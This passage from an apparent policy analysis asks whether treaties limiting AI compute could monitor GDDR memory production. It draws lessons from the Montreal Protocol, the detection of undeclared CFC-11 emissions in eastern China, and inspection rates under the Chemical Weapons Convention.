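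More companies may start making HBM. Tom's Hardware expected the Chinese memory companies CXMT, XMC and YMTC to be able to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 or 2027. Wang and colleagues forecast that CXMT's share of the wafers used for HBM worldwide will rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028.

The difference probably reflects demand. China badly needs HBM and can't freely import it, but this rule doesn't stop it from importing GDDR. Restrictions on GDDR could also lead a fourth company to start making it. CXMT's poor HBM yields are weak evidence that it would struggle with GDDR, because part of the loss comes from stacking, which GDDR doesn't need.

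### CFC producers and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty that worked by restricting a small industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam before scientists found that they damage the ozone layer. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987 and later tightened it to require an end to nearly all CFC production by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones.

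There were clearly more CFC producers in 1987 than there are GDDR producers now, though their number is hard to establish. In the United States alone, seven firms made CFCs or halons, a related group of gases. Others operated in Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and elsewhere, and communist countries published little about their industries.

Production was still concentrated by region. Companies that reported to an American trade association made about 807,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1987, and their plants in the United States and the European Community made 77% of it. But output at their plants elsewhere grew by 36% in one year, while American and European output barely changed. HFCs, gases that replaced CFCs in many uses, were also made mostly in rich countries at first, but China and India later accounted for half of world output, according to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy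 organisation.

Governments, not companies, report to the treaty body. Each member has to supply figures for its production, imports and exports. The protocol then calculates national consumption, as NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A treaty body can check this trade data by comparing one country's reported exports with its partners' reported imports. The comparison can't reveal a hidden factory that sells only within its own country, because the factory's output is never reported and never crosses a border. It would also miss unreported memory that a Chinese fab supplied to a Chinese AI project.

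Having a few powerful producers helped governments reach an agreement on CFCs, mainly because those producers came to want one. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that regulation gave DuPont, the largest CFC maker, and a few others a chance to sell more profitable substitutes as CFCs became less profitable. Public alarm about the ozone hole and the threat of domestic laws added pressure. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that DuPont and the British firm ICI opposed a binding agreement before they supported it.

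Other parts of the treaty would have been useful whether there were three producers or thirty. Members agreed to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993, so countries that stayed out would lose trade. A fund paid developing countries to close their CFC plants.

Memory makers have less incentive to support a treaty than DuPont had. Tracking GDDR would not give Samsung, SK hynix and Micron a more profitable replacement to sell, and inspections would expose their trade secrets. They might still support a treaty to avoid harsher rules.

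### CFC-11 production that nobody declared

By the 2000s, the Montreal Protocol had almost eliminated declared production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. China closed five of its last six CFC plants in July 2007. A monitor who counted declared suppliers would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

Montzka and colleagues found otherwise in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). They used regular measurements of air at remote sites around the world, far from any factory. The reasoning behind such work starts from a simple balance:

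change in M = E − M / τ

M is the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, E is the amount emitted each year and τ is the gas's average lifetime, about 50 years. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so E was never zero. But if M starts falling more slowly than expected and τ has not changed, E must have gone up.

The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. Using a simple model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, or about 25%. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases.

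The main alternative explanation was that the atmosphere had changed, for example by mixing or breaking down the gas more slowly. Montzka and colleagues tested this with more detailed, three-dimensional models and found that such changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase. The rest was too large and too sudden to come from old products, so they concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11.

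In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby and colleagues located much of the source using frequent measurements from two stations downwind of China, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations at the stations jumped when the wind blew from a polluting region. The researchers then used computer models of the winds to work out what amount of emissions from each place would best explain the measurements.

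Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, plus or minus 3,000. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The researchers could not locate the rest, partly because many regions have no measuring stations nearby.

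The global increase in emissions equaled only about 1.6% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the reporting companies made in 1987. The hidden output was probably larger than the emissions, because foam releases the gas slowly. Even so, nobody published evidence of the change until 2018, though it had begun around 2012. China increased its enforcement after the findings became public, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

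The delay would be far too long for an AI treaty, because a hidden cluster of 160 H100s could reach the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about ten weeks.

Diverted memory would be even harder to detect. CFC-11 eventually escapes from foam and spreads through the air around the world, where anybody with the right instruments can measure it, but a GDDR chip in a hidden data centre releases nothing that would distinguish it from a chip in a games console. Data centres use electricity and give off heat, but satellites may miss a small data centre, and neither the electricity use nor the heat shows which memory it contains.

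CFC-11 measurements were also easier to interpret, because legal production had nearly ended and any unexplained increase was suspicious. GDDR production would remain legal, so even a perfect measurement of world supply would not show whether any had gone to a prohibited buyer.

Memory is easier to control than CFC-11 in one respect, because a small workshop can make CFC-11 with fairly simple equipment, while a new DRAM fab costs more than $10 billion. The CFC-11 case is therefore poor evidence that somebody could build a secret memory industry, but it is better evidence that reports from known suppliers can look normal while a violation goes on elsewhere.

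### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the Montreal Protocol because its inspectors visit chemical plants. It groups chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and ordinary uses. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. The convention also covers thousands of plants that make other organic chemicals and could in principle switch to making weapons.

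The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out 241 industrial inspections a year in the late 2010s. The site numbers in this table are approximate.

| Class | Sites open to inspection | Inspections a year | Share inspected each year | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 27 | 11 | 41% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 200 | 42 | 21% | 5 years |
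| Schedule 3 | 400 | 19 | 5% | 21 years |
| Other chemical plants | 4,300 | 169 | 4% | 25 years |

The share of sites inspected falls as the number of sites grows, but that is not the only reason it falls. There are about ten times as many other chemical plants as Schedule 3 sites, yet inspectors visit almost the same share of each. There are twice as many Schedule 3 sites as Schedule 2 sites, but the share inspected is about three quarters lower. The OPCW also concentrates on the most dangerous chemicals, and the convention allows more intrusive inspections for them.

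Schedule 1 has few sites partly because the convention tightly restricts who may make these chemicals and in what amounts. The high inspection rate is therefore not independent evidence that a small industry is easy to control.

The convention's own limits show the effect of numbers more directly. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants together, a country with n declared sites need not accept more than

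3 + 0.05 × n

inspections a year, or 20 if that is lower. Because of the cap, a country with more plants receives proportionally fewer visits.

| Declared sites in a country | Most inspections a year | Largest share inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

DRAM production would be at the favourable end of this range. The world probably has a few dozen DRAM fabs at most. A treaty body that made as many visits as the OPCW does could inspect each of 40 fabs six times a year, or each of 20 fabs monthly. Extending inspections from GDDR makers to LPDDR and DDR makers would therefore cost more but remain practical, as long as every government admitted the inspectors. The number of sites would become a serious problem only further along the supply chain, among card manufacturers, distributors and shops.

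Memory production may also be harder to hide from an announced visit. The OPCW gives 120 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 3 site. A fab could remove finished chips in that time, but each wafer spends roughly three months in production, so inspectors would still find most of the unfinished wafers.

However, inspectors at a chemical plant can check for equipment and residues that do not fit the declared product, and a trace of sarin would be incriminating wherever they found it. At a memory plant, they could not identify chips destined for a hidden AI project by examining them, because those chips would be identical to ones destined for graphics cards.

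Chlorine is in some ways more like GDDR than sarin is. It has so many ordinary uses that the convention does not list it in any schedule, although using it as a weapon is illegal. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped both sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah in 2017, more than three years after Syria joined the convention. Routine industry inspections gave no warning of the attacks, and the investigators relied on witnesses, medical records, and samples and weapon remains from the attack sites.

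Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, if they suspect a violation. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A similar right in an AI treaty could let inspectors enter a building that intelligence services already suspected, but the three GDDR makers could help locate the building only if one of their sales records led to it.
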